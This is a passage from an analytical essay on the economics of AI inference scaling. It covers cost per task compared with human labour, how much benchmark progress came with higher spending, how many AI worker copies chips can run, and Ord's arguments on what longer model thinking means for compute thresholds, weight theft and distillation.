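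Checking the output may cost more than the inference. Suppose an engineer takes 10 minutes to check each attempt at a two-hour task. Each check then costs 8% as much as having a person do the task. One success takes two attempts on average, so checking comes to 17% per success, nearly three times the 6% for tokens.

The problem gets much worse for tasks well beyond a model's horizon. If a model is equally likely to go wrong at every moment, its chance of success halves with each additional horizon's worth of work. On a task ten times its horizon, it would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person charges, one success would cost about 31 times the human price. Ord thinks success probably falls more slowly, following a curve from a later reanalysis of METR's data. On that curve, I get about 16 attempts per success, which would cost roughly half the human price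 in tokens. But if checking each attempt cost 8% of the human price, checking all 16 would cost more than having a person do the task. Ord suggested on the forum that human checking might be the real obstacle to retrying so often.

Models can look much less cost-effective on other benchmarks than on METR's. According to Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, the leading model on a test of long office tasks in June 2026 cost about $31 per task and got everything right in 3% of them. That is about $1,000 for each fully correct result, enough to pay a $120-an-hour engineer for more than eight hours. The standard is strict, since a report with one mistake may still be useful, but an employer who needs the whole job done correctly would have to calculate the cost this way.

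METR's tasks are also unusually well specified. A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that engineers spend much of their day working out what the task is. An agent without an engineer's background may try many wrong approaches first, so its costs could rise faster than the length of the task.

### When higher spending does explain the progress

Gundlach and colleagues found one benchmark where spending seems to matter a great deal. They fitted two equations to the scores of the models on their price frontier, with scores converted to log-odds:

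log-odds of score = *a* + *b* × time

log-odds of score = *a*′ + *b*′ × time + *c* × log(price of running the benchmark)

The first gives the overall rate of progress, *b*, and the second gives the rate at a constant price, *b*′. If *b*′ is much smaller than *b*, much of the progress coincided with higher spending.

| Benchmark | Progress per year, in log-odds | Progress per year at a constant price | Share associated with higher prices |
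|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

The claim that higher spending accounted for about half of the progress comes from the GPQA Diamond result, and it depends on the choice of models. Gundlach and colleagues also compare the record-setting models with this price-adjusted trend. The records rose 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on OTIS Mock AIME. On GPQA Diamond, that means about a third of the progress disappears at a constant price, rather than half. When they adjusted for price within the record-setters alone, the GPQA Diamond rate didn't change, but there were only seven of these models. The SWE-bench figures rest on 13 data points and are very uncertain.

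They suggest that AIME and SWE-bench gained more from RL, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference. This would count against Ord, who attributed 92% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement on OTIS Mock AIME to longer thinking. But a constant price doesn't mean a constant number of tokens. When tokens get several times cheaper each year, the same money buys several times as much thinking. Longer thinking could therefore have produced most of the gains on AIME without raising the cost, and those gains would appear in the regression as an effect of time.

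The accuracy gained from extra reasoning tokens may also depend on the kind of question. *The Reasoning Tax* compared this gain across 151 runs on seven benchmarks and found it was larger on tasks that need a chain of inferences than on tasks that mostly need recall or that models had nearly mastered. GPQA Diamond tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, so gaining a point there may take more tokens.

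The GPQA Diamond result is consistent with the flat cost ratio on METR's tasks because GPQA's questions stay the same length. A person would charge the same to answer one in 2025 as in 2024, so when a model costs more to run on it, the cost ratio rises, which is what Greenblatt means by inference scaling. METR's measure includes larger tasks as models become able to do them, so the human cost rises as well.

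The growth in bills also fits both accounts. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. On METR's tasks, a horizon that doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months grows 12-fold to 16-fold in a year. If the cost ratio stays at 3%, the cost of a task at the horizon grows by the same factor. Nobody could distinguish this growth from wasteful spending by looking only at the bills.

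A rise in the ratio of AI cost to human cost does little harm while the ratio is tiny. The median model on the price frontier ran the whole GPQA Diamond test for about 8 cents, so its cost could rise many times over before a human expert became competitive. By contrast, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which people find easy. Ord's worry applies to cases like this, at least until the price comes down. When chips are scarce, heavy token use also reduces the number of AI workers that a given fleet can run.

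## Running many copies of a trained AI worker

Chips limit how many AI workers a developer can run and affect what each one costs. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and the developer can use the same chips to run the model once training ends. If the model's skill is in its weights, each copy needs few chips, so the developer can run a huge number of copies almost immediately. If the skill depends on long thinking, each copy needs a much larger share of the chips, so the new ability reaches fewer tasks at first.

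Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference compute affects how fast an ability spreads. By his reading of the o1 chart, ten times as much RL compute raises the score as much as 3.2 times as much inference compute. With a fixed amount of compute for running copies, a developer that scales RL can run as many as before, while one that scales inference can run about a third as many.

### One skill at 1, 10 and 100 chips

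Suppose a developer has a million chips, each costing $3 an hour to own and power, and has just trained a model that can do a software engineer's job at a human pace. The table compares three versions of this invented worker that are equally skilled but need different amounts of thinking.

| Chips per worker | Workers at once | Full-time engineers they match | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 4.2 million | $3 |
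| 10 | 100,000 | 420,000 | $30 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 42,000 | $300 |

The third column is larger than the second because the AI works all 168 hours of the week, while an engineer works 40. If an engineer charges $120 an hour, the first version costs a fortieth as much as the engineer and the last costs two and a half times as much. The developer would sell the first version to everyone and keep the last for jobs where no engineer is available.

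The disadvantage shrinks with time, but the cost of running each worker and the number of workers a developer can run change at different rates. Roodman measured a 13-fold yearly fall in prices, but part of that came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't help a developer get more work out of chips it already owns. The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues credited to better algorithms is a fairer guess at how many more workers the same chips could run.

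The fleet can grow too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could do. By this estimate, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The next table applies these rates to the 100-chip worker.

| | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
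| Hourly cost, falling 5-fold a year | $300 | $60 | $12 |
| Hourly cost, falling 13-fold a year | $300 | $23 | $1.80 |
| Workers on the original million chips | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Workers if the fleet's capacity also grows 4.6-fold a year | 10,000 | 138,000 | 1.9 million |

Within a year, the worker is cheaper than an engineer at either rate. But after two years, the original chips could still run fewer workers than the 10-chip version could have supplied on the first day. Matching the million copies of the one-chip version would take a little over four years on the original chips, or about 21 months with a growing fleet. The last row is probably too high, because the two growth rates may count some of the same software improvements and Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow.

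Costs might also fall more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. The buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than tokens got cheaper. If costs only halve each year, the 100-chip worker stays more expensive than the engineer for about 15 months. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that Roodman's rate is faster partly because it follows the cheapest way to reach a given score. A buyer who switches models promptly should therefore see costs fall faster than Zhu's index.

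### How many agents existing chips could run

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post from November 2024, gives the basic formula for estimating how many copies of an AI worker can run at once, which is the available compute divided by the compute one worker needs. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers that year.

Much better data on both quantities have since appeared. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast Nvidia's newest chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, so dividing the total output by 35 gives the largest number of sessions the chips could run at once.

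| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Sessions at once | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The same chips can run 40 times as many sessions with the shortest context as with the longest. To write each new token, the chip must read stored data about all the earlier ones, so each token uses more of the chip's capacity as the text grows. A chain of thought lengthens the text, so ten times as much thinking can take more than ten times as many chips. This makes the copying problem somewhat worse than in the invented example.

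The middle row agrees fairly well with a direct measurement. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300 handled 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 handled 1.4. At $3 per chip-hour, an agent on the GB300 costs about five cents an hour. Even the example's one-chip worker uses as much hardware as 57 of these agents, so the example assumes a much more demanding worker than a typical 2026 coding agent.

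In the most recent estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips, to calculate how many chips could be made from 2025 to 2027. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Running today's most capable models nonstop, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees.

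Choosing the most capable models therefore cuts the number of copies by a factor of 11 to 57. Some of that reduction comes from larger models rather than longer thinking, but it is about as large as the step from 1 chip to 10 or more in the example. The estimates measure hours of work, not its quality, and assume that every chip runs agents. But developers also need chips for research and training, and other uses compete for them too. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold.

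### What Ord expected to change

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, worked out what would follow if developers put most of their additional compute into longer thinking for customers. He started from Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run it on only 1% as many tasks. The developer could instead keep all the copies and let each one work 100 times more slowly. The total work done each day would be the same either way. Amodei put AI systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slower copies might take longer than a person.

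This would make the arrival of the first AI systems that can do a person's job less abrupt. If such systems cost far less than a salary from the start, the developer could use the profits to rent more chips, run more copies and earn more again. That loop can't start while they cost more than a salary, so researchers could study their safety, and political leaders could see them demonstrated, before they transformed the economy.

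Stolen weights would also be worth less. In the example, a thief with 10,000 chips could run 10,000 copies of the one-chip worker but only 100 copies of the 100-chip worker. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The more inference they need, the less the download is worth and the less it spreads dangerous capabilities.

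Ord (2025) returned to the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, now expecting the importance of stolen and open weights to fall only "somewhat". He added that somebody who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon is an important exception, because they don't need thousands of copies. If extra thinking improves performance on a few tasks, more models become good enough to be dangerous for that purpose. Running one copy of the 100-chip worker nonstop for a month would cost about $216,000, which would deter a company looking for cheap labour much more than a well-funded attacker.

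Longer thinking would also make it harder for governments to track frontier AI by watching the largest data centres. A training run works best with all of its chips in one place, while a developer can spread inference over many sites. Ord also expects export controls on chips and checks on cloud customers to become less effective.

### Models below the training threshold

Several laws use training compute to decide which models or developers need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's AI safety law uses 10²⁶, as did a since-rescinded US executive order. Customers can give a model more inference compute after training ends, so a model below the threshold might perform like one well above it.

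Ord's early paper gives a rule of thumb for this:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that then uses 10,000 times the inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8), or nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. In the October report, ten times the inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, so the same model would perform like one trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

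The calculation assumes that the model can make good use of 10,000 times the inference, but many models can't. GPT-4o's nearly flat curve on METR's tasks is an example of what Ord calls a plateau. He also points out that more heavily trained models benefit from inference too, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the threshold. By October he no longer wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach, and he argued that a weaker link between training compute and danger did not justify abandoning thresholds.

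The link has weakened for other reasons too. Going by Anthropic's disclosures, a rule that applied the 10²⁶-operation threshold to each model separately would miss most 2026 Claude models, regardless of how much compute they used at inference. California's law reduces this problem by using compute and revenue together to identify companies rather than individual models.

Ord considers two fixes. Regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained in ways that let them use a lot of inference. This would cover more of the right models but lose the clear line that makes thresholds useful. Regulators could also test what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account.

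By September 2026 other researchers had reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training compute remains useful for initial screening but regulators also need rules for inference. It sorts the possible methods into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. Its main criticism is that the people designing these methods and those proposing rules have mostly ignored each other.

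### Inference that becomes training

All of these consequences concern inference for customers. Developers also run models internally to produce training data. They do this inference only once, and every later copy of the trained model benefits. RL already works partly this way. ScaleRL, for example, used most of its chips only to generate answers.

Distillation extends the idea by training a model to reproduce an expensive model's good answers with less thinking. If the 100-chip worker recorded 100,000 hours of work at $300 an hour, the data would cost $30 million, and 10,000 copies could produce them in ten hours. If a new model learned the same skill from these records and needed only 10 chips, it would save $270 an hour, and the data would pay for themselves after about 111,000 hours of work. The same fleet could now run 100,000 copies, which would finish that work in just over an hour.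 Even if training and failed attempts made the project 100 times as expensive, the fleet would recover the cost within five days.

If distillation works, the developer has little reason to keep selling the 100-chip version for long. This is the best reply to Ord's argument about copies, because long thinking would then limit how many copies can run only until the next model has learned from it.

It also lets a developer repeat the process, using the improved model to produce still better training data. Ord takes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as proof that this can work:

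1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, calling the network thousands of times, and so finds better moves than the network would suggest alone.
3. DeepMind's algorithm trains the network to predict the results of the search.
4. The improved network guides the next round of games.

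By Ord's count, the program went through this cycle about 1,160 times in 40 days. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points lower would win about five games in a million. Training had moved much of the skill from inference into the weights, but a large part still depended on search.

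Ord is unsure whether language models can repeat this success. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or each round might take too long or need a larger model. No laboratory had visibly managed it by October 2025, which he also took as a warning sign. Microsoft AI has since done something similar on a small scale by passing reasoning from one base model to the next. But it kept raising the limit on answer length, so the new models didn't learn to do without long thinking. Epoch AI has also observed that heavily distilled models seem brittle, which is another reason to doubt that distillation keeps all of the original skill.

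If it works, the consequences for governance are nearly the opposite of those of having models think longer for customers. The finished model is cheap to run, so copies spread quickly and stolen weights are valuable again. Inference used to make training data counts as training compute under the EU's law, so the model would probably exceed the threshold. But the duties apply only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could improve its best model for months without outsiders knowing. Anthropic's best unreleased model of November 2026 was clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish the figures. Ord would require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

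### How large the effects would be

A LessWrong commenter agreed with Ord's conclusions about governance "on the margin" but expected every effect to be too small to change the basic strategic situation. Ord replied that this depends on how much more inference is needed for progress. He wrote that a further 100-fold increase wouldn't have so much impact, but a 1,000-fold or million-fold increase would be more of an issue.

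Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027, running a model that needs little compute, could match the working hours of 8 billion people. If so, a worker that needs 100 times as much compute could still match 80 million people, one that needs 1,000 times as much could match 8 million, and one that needs a million times as much could match 8,000. The commenter is therefore right about the number of workers after a 100-fold increase, at least when counting all the world's chips, though a single developer has only a fraction of them.

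Ord's case is stronger on cost. On METR's tasks, recent leading models cost about 3% as much as a human, and 100 times as much inference would raise that to about 300%. The first systems with the new skill would then cost more than the people they could replace, as Ord expected. But if their cost fell between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, they would match the human price after five to eight months. With 1,000 times as much inference, that would take 16 to 25 months.
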